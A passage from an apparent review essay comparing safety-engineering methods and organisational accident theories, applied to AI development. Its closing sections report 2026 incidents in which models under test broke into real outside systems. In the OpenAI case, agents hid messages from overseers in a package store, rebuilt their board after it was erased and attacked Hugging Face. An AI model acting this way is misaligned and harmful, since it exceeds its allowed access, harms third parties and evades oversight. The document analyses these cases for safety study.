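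FMEA nearly identified the first of these problems. Its table listed the lack of any requirement to filter sensitive data as one reason such data might reach the training set. But this was recorded only as the cause of a filtering failure, and the analysis did not cover who should have supplied the requirement or when.

Part of the difference came from how the analyst set up the two methods. The FMEA listed the steps for filtering the data, while the STPA diagram included the teams that decided what to filter. If the FMEA had included "send the filtering requirements" as a step, "sent too late" would have been an obvious failure mode. As in the retailer's case, STPA's advantage is that it leads the analyst to include whoever controls the process.

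The comparison is also weak because the same person did both analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other. The researchers describe what STPA added to FMEA but do not list anything that only FMEA found. A fairer test would give separate groups the same documents and amount of time, with each group using one method.

Rismani and colleagues present the results as an illustration rather than a full safety analysis. No product team carried out the analysis, and the researchers had to make assumptions about parts of the organisation they were studying. The late requirements are therefore a plausible problem that they did not observe directly. They compared their findings with published work, but this comparison could not confirm a hazard nobody had written about. They acknowledge that predictions of failures that have not yet occurred are hard to validate.

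### A version of STPA for AI developers

The interviews had suggested that STPA's terminology would put people off. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) responded in *From Silos to Systems* with PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety. They developed it by applying ordinary STPA to three cases and recording how they had to interpret each step.

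The first case was software at a Dutch hospital that warns doctors of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) in premature babies. The second was a Canadian research project on software that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes. The third was artists' use of text-to-image software. This case is not a separate test of the method, because it draws on the same interviews and workshops as *Beyond the ML Model* and reports the same numbers of unsafe control actions.

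PHASE keeps all four steps of STPA. The table shows how it adapts them.

| Step | What PHASE asks the analyst to do |
|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Consider safety, performance and social losses, such as privacy or justice, and list no more than ten losses |
| Control structure | Choose a part of development or use to analyse, and begin with three or four controllers and controlled processes |
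| Unsafe control actions | Use STPA's four types, but allow for models whose behaviour changes or that acquire new abilities |
| Loss scenarios | Look for flawed decisions, mistaken beliefs and missing feedback, as in ordinary STPA |

Rismani and colleagues found that most of STPA could be applied to AI unchanged, and that the third and fourth steps needed little more than suitable examples. The biggest change is to the first step, where analysts used to thinking about injuries and property damage need help recognising other losses.

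The sepsis case shows that an AI model's place in a control structure depends on how an organization uses it. When doctors are free to ignore the alarm, it gives them feedback and they remain in control. If the hospital requires them to use it, the alarm constrains what they do, so the analyst places it above them in the diagram. A false alarm could then do more harm, even though the software is the same.

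The analysis also found a hazard in the data for the sepsis model. Some information in a baby's record may exist only because a doctor already suspects sepsis. For example, if doctors order a particular blood test whenever they are worried, a model trained on those records could learn that the test is a sign of sepsis. It could score well on past cases but would give no early warning, because the test would appear in the record only after a doctor had become suspicious.

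Data scientists already know to look for this kind of mistake, so they might have caught it without STPA. The analysis added a possible explanation, that the people preparing the data had not consulted the doctors who knew why each entry was there. That suggests changing how the teams work together as well as correcting the dataset.

In the insulin case, the software sets the dose and its timing, a pump delivers the insulin, and a sensor reports the patient's glucose level. The researchers listed 17 unsafe control actions for this part of the system, such as a dose that is too large or too late. The control structure gave the patient no direct way to send feedback to the software or the pump, so if the sensor were wrong, a patient who felt ill could not report it through this system.

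### Weaknesses in the guideline

Including more kinds of loss makes it even harder to decide in STPA whose losses come first. PHASE's running example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The four losses in the example are losses of justice and privacy, but also of the toolmaker's reputation and the judge's credibility. Rismani and colleagues expect such a list to start a discussion about priorities.

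The example also blurs the distinction between a hazard and its cause. One of its hazards is that the judge misuses the system, and the corresponding unsafe control action is that the judge enters incorrect information, which is almost the same event. Leveson and Thomas would have the analyst begin with a state of the system, such as a court relying on a wrong score. The analyst would then also find errors that are not the judge's fault, such as an out-of-date criminal record.

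The example does later include a useful cause, the software's lack of feedback about the quality of the data the judge enters. A beginner who copied its first step might still concentrate on the user's mistakes and overlook other ways the same harm could happen.

PHASE also stops before the analyst decides what to change. It explains that the next task is to turn the scenarios into safety requirements, but doesn't give the details. A team that completed it would have a list of ways its product could cause harm, but would still need to choose the remedies, pay for them and check that they worked. The interviews suggested that many risk assessments ran into trouble at this stage.

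### How people tried PHASE

Four graduate students tested an early draft of the guideline, and Rismani and colleagues used their comments to clarify the language. The researchers also taught the guideline in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems and presented it at workshops, including one at Stanford.

The PHASE paper reports that the trials helped validate and improve the guideline, but gives no other results. It does not report how long the students took, which hazards they found or whether students who analysed the same system agreed. The trials therefore show that people without much experience could give useful comments on PHASE, but not that a machine-learning team could use it to make a product safer.

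Agreement between analysts would be especially worth measuring, because the results depend heavily on where each analyst draws the system's boundary. In the sepsis case, the researchers left nurses and parents out of the diagram for simplicity. Another analyst could reasonably have included nurses, who might notice that a baby looked unwell while the software reported a low risk, and found different hazards.

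PHASE may also be hard to fit into a company's schedule. Rismani and colleagues say that it requires expertise and time, and that companies have often lacked the staff, money or incentives to use earlier methods of this kind. In one of their scenarios, a responsible-AI analyst is too busy to review a dataset before launch. Asking that analyst to do a full hazard analysis as well could make the problem worse, unless the company gave them more time or postponed the launch.

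### Studies in the public sector

Government bodies also use machine learning, and many of the people affected cannot choose a different provider. *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) is an empirical study of how lessons from system safety could make these systems safer. TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer* (2024) gives discrimination and large-scale mistakes as examples of harms these lessons might help prevent.

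A more recent case study, *Understanding the affordances and constraints of explainable AI* (2026), examines a model that a major Dutch city had used to help officials detect welfare fraud. Researchers have developed many techniques for explaining a model's decisions, but they rarely consider the institution in which the model operates. The case study uses system safety methods to examine that setting. The city had already stopped using the model, so the analysis could help explain its problems but not prevent harm to the people it had assessed.

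In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) similarly look for weaknesses that emerge when people use a model. They argue that many machine-learning applications fail to deliver the promised benefits. Their argument supports analysing more than the model, but it does not show that STPA or any other method would have prevented those failures.

### How strong the evidence is

No product team used FMEA or STPA on its own product in the three studies led by Rismani. Practitioners in the interview study heard a short explanation of the methods, and researchers did the analyses in the other two studies. The text-to-image product was partly hypothetical. The two medical systems were real projects but were not in ordinary use. The insulin software was still at the research stage, and the sepsis model ran in the background without doctors acting on its warnings.

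The studies also do not report that a developer changed a design because of a hazard they had found, and they do not compare the amount of harm with and without the methods. The same is true of Carlucci and colleagues' later work on coding agents.

This evidence also comes from a small group of people. Rismani and colleagues knew of only a handful of earlier attempts to apply STPA to AI, including *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* by Jatho and colleagues (2023). Jatho and one of his co-authors, Joshua Kroll, had also worked on the interview study, and Dobbe co-wrote both the PHASE paper and the public-sector study by Delfos and colleagues. Their experience makes them well qualified to adapt the methods, but most of them were already interested in system safety, so trials by people with no stake in the outcome would be useful.

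Rismani and colleagues credit safety engineering with significant reductions in accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices, which gives some reason for optimism. But they note that its successful adoption in medical devices and cars came with changes in regulation and in how companies were organised. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the methods, and an AI company that adopted only the methods might see much less benefit.

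Measuring an effect on serious harm would take a large study. Suppose an AI product has an average of 0.2 serious incidents a year and hazard analysis halves that rate. A randomised trial of the method would need to follow about 235 products in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If researchers counted smaller faults that were ten times as common, about 24 products in each group would be enough. Both figures assume that incidents are independent and that both groups report them equally well. The second assumption is doubtful, because a team that has just done a hazard analysis may notice and report more faults.

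A cheaper test could use products that have already caused harm. Researchers could give several teams the design documents from before the harm occurred, without saying what happened, and give each team the same number of hours to look for hazards. Some teams would use STPA, some FMEA and some no formal method. If the STPA teams found the actual cause more often, without listing many more false leads, companies would have some of the concrete evidence that the practitioners asked for in 2022.

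## Organisational drift in companies that build AI

The practitioners Rismani et al. interviewed expected their own companies to be the main obstacle to better safety methods. Kroll et al. and Barkett et al. both examine this obstacle, drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* accident. They argue that ordinary pressures and habits can lead a company to accept dangers that its own staff have found.

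### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings, which sealed the joints of the booster rockets, had let hot gas through. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had argued against going ahead because the forecast was below freezing. A presidential commission concluded that NASA's managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, had knowingly taken a chance and broken the agency's rules.

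Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she began her research expecting to confirm this. She picked the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that all three had complied with NASA's rules. For example, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint, which its members took to mean he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document allowing an exception after engineers had done an extra review.

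Vaughan also found that the same sequence repeated from flight to flight. Engineers discovered damage to the O-rings, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable. When the next shuttle returned safely, that decision became a precedent, and over the years they accepted more and more damage. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they also added a heat-resistant putty, and their repeated fixes seemed to work. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its safety norms because no disaster has followed.

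Vaughan gives three causes. The first is the precedents themselves, which created a shared belief that it was safe to fly with damaged seals.

The second is that engineers and managers saw compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on their joints. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

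She calls the third cause structural secrecy. The way NASA divided its work made it hard to see how serious the damage was, even though nobody hid it. A launch review began with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, but by the time it reached the most senior managers, it had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes.

In a later edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) objected that this account substitutes culture for power. On the night before the launch, the engineers pounded tables and raised their voices, and their superiors told them to think like managers. Roger Boisjoly, the launch's most vigorous opponent at the contractor, complained to Vaughan that she had made the engineers sound like puppets.

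Her account explains the earlier flights better, because the engineers who opposed the last launch had approved the others in their own written assessments. Perrow's objection better fits the final night, when some engineers no longer agreed but could not stop the launch. Teaching staff to recognise drift might therefore help while everyone still agrees, but once they disagree, somebody worried about safety needs the authority to say no.

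### Error-inducing systems

Perrow calls an industry an "error-inducing system" when its structure and incentives encourage errors and defeat attempts to correct them. His main example is shipping. Hetherington and colleagues (2006) list the causes he identified: the social organisation of the crew, economic pressure, the structure of the industry, insurance, and the difficulty of regulating ships internationally.

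The loss of the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* shows the economic pressure. Perrow recounts that the captain would have had to wait five days for another suitable tide if he reached port late, so he took a riskier route through the Scilly Isles at full speed to save about six hours. Fishing boats delayed his turn, and he had forgotten to take the steering off automatic. The ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil.

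The shipping industry also had trouble learning from such accidents. Leo Tasca, a student of Perrow's, compared the official reports on four collisions with the evidence from later court cases. In all four, government investigators had neglected or left out the facts that made the shipowners liable. Perrow suspected that investigators could do this because shipping had weak unions and scattered customers, so no powerful group insisted on a fair inquiry.

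Marine transport is accident-prone, yet Perrow's chart puts it among the systems with linear interactions, alongside dams. An industry can therefore be accident-prone without the interactive complexity that normal accidents require. The same could be true of AI, however the disputes about the complexity of neural networks are resolved. It would depend on whether anyone with influence loses money when a model harms somebody, and so has a reason to find out why.

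### Six lessons from earlier disasters

Kroll and colleagues list six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters that they think AI developers are also failing to learn. The table gives one disaster and one AI counterpart for each lesson.

| Lesson | Past disaster | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Therac-25, a radiation machine: operators and regulators discounted early incidents | A healthcare model used past spending as a measure of need, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were |
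| Incentives favour growth over safety | Boeing 737 MAX: business pressure led the company to suppress safety work | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Rushing becomes permanent | Chernobyl: operators ran a delayed safety test late at night, after factories had used the power to meet quotas | Companies release trial versions that others then depend on |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank: an internal test revealed a danger from rising interest rates, so staff changed the model's assumptions | Companies pass findings about harm to lawyers and publicists |
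| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl: investigators found no specific part that had failed | Companies treat filters and benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Organisations push responsibility downwards | Air France 447: the pilots took the blame for a crash that arose from how they and the automation interacted | A nurse takes the blame for not catching a chatbot's dangerous advice about medicines |

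The evidence for the right-hand column is uneven. Researchers have documented the healthcare model in detail, but the statement that safety reviewers have no veto is a generalisation without reference to a specific company. The lessons also overlap, and Chernobyl is an example of three of them. They are so broad that they could fit almost any disaster, and probably also describe many organisations that never had a disaster.

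The 737 MAX is the fullest example of how incentives can shape a design. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing could respond to a new Airbus model faster and more cheaply by modifying the 737 than by designing a new aircraft. If regulators approved the result as a variant of the 737, airlines could also avoid costly simulator training. Boeing added software called MCAS to offset the effect of the larger engines on handling. MCAS was originally designed to push the nose down only in the rare cases when the plane was pitched steeply up. Boeing then gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In both 737 MAX crashes, MCAS reacted to faulty sensor data and the pilots could not override it in time.

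Regulators did not stop this. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing cited the system's good record in a military tanker, although the 737's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to Barkett and colleagues, a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns about the process.

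### Whether anyone could have foreseen these disasters

Kroll and colleagues write that the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Bhopal and *Challenger* were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon". Perrow, by contrast, describes accidents whose causes never occurred to the designers.

The two views conflict less than they seem, because Perrow did not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or *Challenger* as normal accidents. He also wrote about companies that knew of the danger. Before an explosion spread dioxin over Seveso in Italy, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche told officials at its plant there to promptly pay neighbours whose farm animals kept dying. Perrow calls Seveso a component failure accident.

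The two views differ on Three Mile Island. Most of the failures in that accident had happened before, but the operators had never seen them together. Both views can be right about such an accident, because engineers may know every individual failure that can occur in a plant but have examined hardly any of the combinations.

Vaughan's findings are harder to reconcile with the claim that people knew of the hazards and did not act. NASA's engineers studied the O-rings after flights, made repairs and wrongly concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

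She also found that hindsight had distorted the official inquiry. Of the 15 working engineers in the pre-launch discussion, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. It also emphasised a memo by Boisjoly that warned of "catastrophe". This was NASA's official category for a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and over 700 parts were in the same category as the boosters. If engineers had written one worried memo about each of those parts, investigators could have found a warning after almost any accident.

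AI companies test their models for many kinds of bad behaviour, so their files probably contain a warning about most of the harms a model might cause. After an accident, one of these warnings will look prophetic. To judge whether the company should have acted on it, an investigator would need to know how many equally serious warnings were not followed by an accident.

### Why a safety culture cannot be installed

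Kroll and colleagues recommend several remedies:

- Give critics independence, access to information and influence over decisions.
- Keep records that link each part of a design to the decision behind it.
- Make it safe for staff to report problems, and hire people with varied backgrounds, who may notice different hazards.
- Involve people outside the company, including those whom a product affects but who do not use it.
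- Rehearse failures, for example by assuming that a project has failed and asking why.
- Protect people who raise concerns, and make companies pay for ignoring known hazards.

They warn that none of these works as a separate component. This point comes from the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they can install. Experiments with devil's advocates, for example, show that a person assigned to disagree has little effect on a team if the others regard the objections as a formality. Records can also become a formality, and a large pile of irrelevant documents may be worse than none.

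Site reliability engineering, already practised in the technology industry, shows what a real commitment involves. A company decides in advance how much downtime it will tolerate. A target of 99.9 per cent availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a service uses up its allowance, engineers can delay launching new features. Managers can often overrule them, but Kroll and colleagues note that the practice deliberately discourages this by requiring a formal review afterwards.

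This works partly because downtime costs the company money. The parachute problem at NASA similarly got attention because boosters were expensive. A model that gives a stranger bad medical advice may cost its developer nothing, so an allowance for harmful answers would be much easier to overrule. Kroll and colleagues accept that outside pressure, such as regulation, is necessary where safety conflicts with a company's interests. They also say researchers have hardly tested whether practices such as better documentation make AI systems safer.

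### Four mechanisms of drift

Barkett and colleagues make a more specific claim than Kroll and colleagues. They identify four mechanisms that recur when organisations normalise deviance, illustrate them with three accidents and argue that all four operate in today's AI companies.

| Mechanism | Main historical case | Evidence offered about AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure: safety work comes to look like delay | *Challenger* | A few companies compete intensely, as do the United States and China |
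| False assurance: people treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety | *Challenger* | Companies rely on benchmark results and trouble-free releases |
| Structural secrecy: warnings do not reach people who can act | Three Mile Island, where operators dealt with anomalies informally | Safety researchers have resigned, saying that products came first |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

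The evidence for production pressure is good where it concerns competition. But Barkett and colleagues also say that people arguing for caution at AI companies now bear the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. The works they cite for this include a 2014 book and a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race, neither of which can show how companies make decisions today.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, has been cited as an example of false assurance. It shows that a model can be dangerous before release, but not that OpenAI had taken its earlier successes as proof of safety.

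The researchers who resigned gave first-hand evidence, and several described standards slipping as one release after another caused no visible harm. However, people who resign in protest are a selected group, much like the seven engineers the commission heard. Colleagues who stayed may disagree with them, or may have stopped noticing the problem. The resignations also fit Perrow's account at least as well as Vaughan's, because if managers heard the researchers' concerns and overruled them, the cause was power rather than structural secrecy.

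"Erosion" is a doubtful name for the fourth mechanism, because oversight cannot erode before it exists, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call the governance of AI "embryonic". "Deviance" raises a similar difficulty, because AI has few settled norms to depart from, whereas NASA had written standards for its seals. Barkett and colleagues reply that without a mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. That is a serious danger, but it differs from the process Vaughan found. The clearest norms available for measuring drift are the companies' own published policies.

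### What three disasters can show

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which they did because the cases ended in disaster. An organisation that faced the same pressures but never had an accident would not have left such a record.

This matters because the mechanisms may be very common. Suppose that 90 per cent of organisations running hazardous technology have all four, and that the mechanisms have no effect on accidents. A researcher who picked three disasters at random would still have a 73 per cent chance of finding all four in every case. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in all five of the industries it covered, including aviation and nuclear power, and take this as a sign that the process is general. But if it is also widespread in organisations that run safely for decades,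 finding it at an AI company is weak evidence that an accident is coming.

Vaughan made one successful prediction. In 1996 she wrote that NASA was again under economic strain and that its flawed system would produce another accident, and the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart seven years later. She gave no date or probability, but she had studied the organisation closely and named a cause that investigators could look for. But she also argues that the gradual acceptance of anomalies is "part of all change", which would include changes for the better.

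Barkett and colleagues caution that "consistency is not proof", and that resignations and revised safety policies could equally be signs of organisations learning under difficult conditions. They acknowledge that failures in AI are harder to measure than a worn O-ring, and that they treat companies and governments as the same kind of organisation. They also acknowledge that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. They reply that knowing about a risk does not prevent drift if the organisation stays the same, though they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

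### Evidence that could settle the question

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that uses public documents. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about safety. If they are drifting, the changes should follow moves by competitors, and the wording should become more permissive.

The timing of policy changes would be hard to interpret. Suppose a company's rivals release 20 important models a year, at random times. About 80 per cent of all dates would then fall within 30 days after a rival's release, so most of the company's policy changes would come soon after one even if competition had no influence. Researchers would need to compare the timing with what would be expected by chance, and there may be too few changes for a clear answer.

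Public documents also leave out the reasons for a change. A company might decide not to release any model that completes more than 5 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks. If each new model slightly exceeded the limit, and the company raised the limit by a fifth each time, it would be over 21 per cent after eight releases. If the company raised it each time because the previous model had caused no visible harm, this would be normalization of deviance. If it had first shown that a new safeguard stopped people from using the model for those tasks, it might have been learning. The published limits would be the same in both cases.

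An investigator could use the company's internal records to distinguish drift from justified exceptions. For each release, the investigator would need the limits set before testing, the results, any exceptions and the reasons given at the time. Repeated exceptions that relied mainly on earlier good luck would support the case for drift. That case would be weaker if the company granted exceptions only on new evidence and sometimes tightened its limits after a surprising result. The investigator should also compare what the testers wrote with what senior managers read, because NASA's warnings lost detail on their way to senior managers.

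Delayed releases would not be enough to show that a company has avoided drift, because an organisation can be cautious about the problems it recognises while it grows used to one it no longer sees as a problem. Vaughan found that NASA postponed launches so often that the press mocked it. *Challenger*'s launch had itself been delayed three times, and the engineers who opposed it had once held up another launch for two months.

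The main difficulty is getting access to company records. Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, plus transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, because the commission had the power to demand records after the accident. An outside body with similar access to AI companies could do the same work before an accident. It could give reviewers the files on a range of harmless and harmful past releases without telling them which were which. If the reviewers found as much drift in the harmless releases as in the harmful ones, the four mechanisms would be poor warning signs of an accident.

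## The theories tested on recorded accidents

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used four military cases to compare normal accident theory and high-reliability theory with his own explanation. He argues that both theories focus on what happens once a system is in use, although engineers make most decisions that affect safety long before then.

Armed forces often buy software through a "waterfall" process. A contractor settles the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the product. Users can try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. Ding expects that, as a result, displays will confuse users, developers won't find out how crews really use the system, and faults that testers find will stay in the product.

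In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air defence system missed an Iraqi missile, which then killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. The system missed because its timing lost precision when its computer ran for long periods. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The cause was already well understood, so this was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

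### Four military cases

For three of his cases, Ding chose accidents that other writers had blamed on complexity or poor training. He looked first for evidence that only his explanation predicts, such as a known fault that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex, and that training could not have fixed. He also asked whether the development process had created the complexity or the unprepared crews cited as causes in the other two theories. The fourth case is a success in which the software was developed differently.

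| Case | Evidence for a normal accident | Evidence for poor organisation | Evidence for flawed development |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988: shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people | The computer may have given the airliner's track number to a plane that was landing | The crew had little experience of the system under stress | The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, although an engineer had demanded this |
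| Patriot, 2003: fired on friendly aircraft in Iraq | Neighbouring radars produced false missile tracks | Inexperienced crews relied too much on automation | Faults in telling friend from foe had appeared in exercises |
| USS *John S. McCain*, 2017: hit an oil tanker, killing ten sailors | Control of the propellers could pass between stations, in a crowded strait | The crew were exhausted and poorly trained | Designers chose touch screens without consulting the navy's own experts |
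| Kabul airlift, 2021: software planned 2,627 flights | The operation was complex and rushed, but had no such accident | There was little time to learn | Developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours |

Of the three Patriot shootdowns that Scharre presented as normal accidents, only the last fits the label well. In that incident, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine into the track of a missile that did not exist. This interaction was unexpected and would have been hard to discover during development.

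This problem played no part in the other two incidents. In one, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. In the other, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Testers had also found that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, but the army neither corrected this nor covered it in training. Both incidents were therefore closer to component failure accidents.

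High-reliability theory does not fully explain the Patriot incidents either. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and even experts would have had little information to justify overruling the computer. Local discretion made things worse on the *McCain*. The captain did not understand some of the automated functions, so he often ran the navigation system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards.

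Ding concludes that development decisions were central in all four cases. He does not reject the other theories, since a bad development process can make a system needlessly complex or leave its crew unable to manage it.

The cases are good evidence that an accident investigation should cover the software's developers. The navy's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* mentioned the captain more than 70 times but never mentioned the company that built the combat system. But three accidents with waterfall software and one success without it cannot show how much the development process affects the accident rate. Ding does not examine waterfall software that worked safely for years, or software that failed even though users had helped design it. He also acknowledges that the evidence for the Kabul software's success comes from only one mission, where a mistake would have had less serious consequences.

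Ding's evidence also fits theories he did not test. An organisation that leaves a known fault in place for years may have come to accept it, as NASA did with its seals. The missing link between users and developers is the kind of gap that Leveson's control structures are meant to reveal. Ding cites her work on outsourced software, so his explanation is better seen as related to system safety than as competing with it.

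### The Uber crash in Tempe

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 documents about the Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles an hour in 2018. They included official investigation records, company documents and detailed news reports.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The car detected Herzberg pushing her bicycle across the road. The software kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each switch made her earlier movements unavailable for predicting her path |
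| 1.5 seconds before | It classed her as "other", assumed she was stationary and adjusted its course slightly |
| 1.2 seconds before | It classed her as a bicycle and recognised an emergency, but a function meant to prevent needless hard braking delayed any response by a second |
| 0.2 seconds before | It sounded an alarm but did not brake hard, because its designers relied on the human operator for that |
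| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

According to the police, Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres) to get clear. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared, a typical hard stop, as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have reached her path about 0.8 seconds later than it did. At a normal walking pace, she would have covered about a metre in that time.

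Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator had looked away from the road 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television programme. Uber had no system for checking that operators stayed alert, and operators could not halt testing if they saw a danger.

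Macrae sorts the causes into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural categories. He draws on several accident theories for this framework but does not test them against each other, so the comparison in the next table is not his and is only illustrative.

| Theory | What it identifies as the cause | Where the explanation is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accident theory | Changing labels, lost movement data and delayed braking combined with an inattentive operator | Uber chose to delay the braking and to rely on one person |
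| High-reliability theory | Nobody watched the operator, and staff could not stop a test | It says little about the software |
| System safety | The software recognised the emergency but did not brake or warn in time, while the operator could brake but had no warning | Almost any accident can be described as inadequate control |
| Normalization of deviance | Uber's cars had driven the circuit about 50,000 times, which may have made one operator seem enough | Macrae's account does not give Uber's reasons for removing the second operator |

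System safety gives the most useful explanation here because it leads directly to a design change. Uber could have let the software brake, or had it warn the operator as soon as it detected the emergency. Uber's operators regularly saw people crossing the road away from pedestrian crossings and were trained to look out for them, but the software was not designed to predict where those people were going. An analyst who compared what the operators knew with the assumptions built into the software could have found that mismatch before the crash.

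However, this does not prove that system safety is the most accurate theory. If every accident is by definition a failure of control, no accident can count as evidence against the theory.

### Models that broke out of their tests

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. In each, the company had asked a version of Claude to find hidden text by breaking into a practice machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. They gained access to outside organisations' systems, and Anthropic discovered this only when it later searched its records.

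*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a larger incident. In May, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages. They also found a way to reach the internet through the store. A team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know the full extent of it. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its security tests. Within days the agents had restored their message board, and they went on to break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers to their test.

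Neither company sorts its incidents by accident theory. The judgements in this table are illustrative and come from none of the published accounts.

| Explanation | Anthropic's four incidents | OpenAI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure | Strong: one configuration error removed the isolation | Partial: the agents exploited security flaws that were previously unknown |
| System accident | Partial: the false statement about internet access made it easier for models to treat real targets as simulated | Strong: separate agents combined their efforts through a tool meant for installing software |
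| Lapse of control | Strong: nobody noticed the open connection or stopped the runs | Strong: early warnings went unheeded, and the monitors OpenAI used elsewhere were not running |
| Drift | Weak: Anthropic describes one regretted compromise in training | Partial: warnings did not reach the right people, but there is no record of leaders gradually accepting the danger |

Anthropic's incidents started much like ordinary component failure accidents. Engineers isolate such tests from the internet because they can foresee what a model told to attack computers might do with a connection. The same outside partner built all four exercises. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* linked breaches at three AI companies to one supplier and called this a problem in the evaluation supply chain. A shared supplier makes a common-mode failure possible, since one mistake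 can remove a safeguard from several companies' tests.

The Hugging Face incident is the best candidate for a normal accident. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) called it one nine days before OpenAI published its full account. The commentary compares the incident with the Morris worm, a student's program that accidentally disabled thousands of computers in 1988, and predicts similar benefits from studying it. But the commentary does not examine whether OpenAI's system was complex or tightly coupled.

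The incident was complex in Perrow's sense. Agents used a tool for installing software to communicate, and they picked up goals from one another. One agent hesitated because an attack on Hugging Face seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Many agents had already found the right answer to their task, but wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

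The coupling is harder to classify. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) conclude in *Deviant Machines* that the test environment, the software store and Hugging Face's systems were more tightly coupled than anyone had modelled. More than seven weeks passed between the first message in May and the outage in July, so OpenAI had time to act, which a nuclear plant's operators often don't have. But once the agents had found a way into Hugging Face, they spread through its systems within about two days.

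OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a similar problem at Hugging Face, where security software correctly combined the first signals but did not rate them as serious enough to call the staff on duty. These failures look like the large, avoidable mistakes that Perrow excluded, so "inevitable" is a doubtful description.

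Barkett and colleagues interpret the incident as drift, and the unheeded warnings fit Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. But NASA's engineers had examined the damage they accepted, whereas the leaders who restarted OpenAI's tests did not understand what had happened. Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that the record fits the pattern these theories describe, which does not show that the theories identify the cause.

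### How much the models' own conduct mattered

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that view in September and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were too willing to risk harm to finish a task.

The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was permitted. It attacked much less often when researchers replayed parts of the test with added signs that the attack was not permitted. An internal research model stopped when it realised it had reached a real system, but it usually continued when researchers replayed the test. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest and published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Clearer evidence that its surroundings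 were real had little effect on its behaviour, and it stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable.

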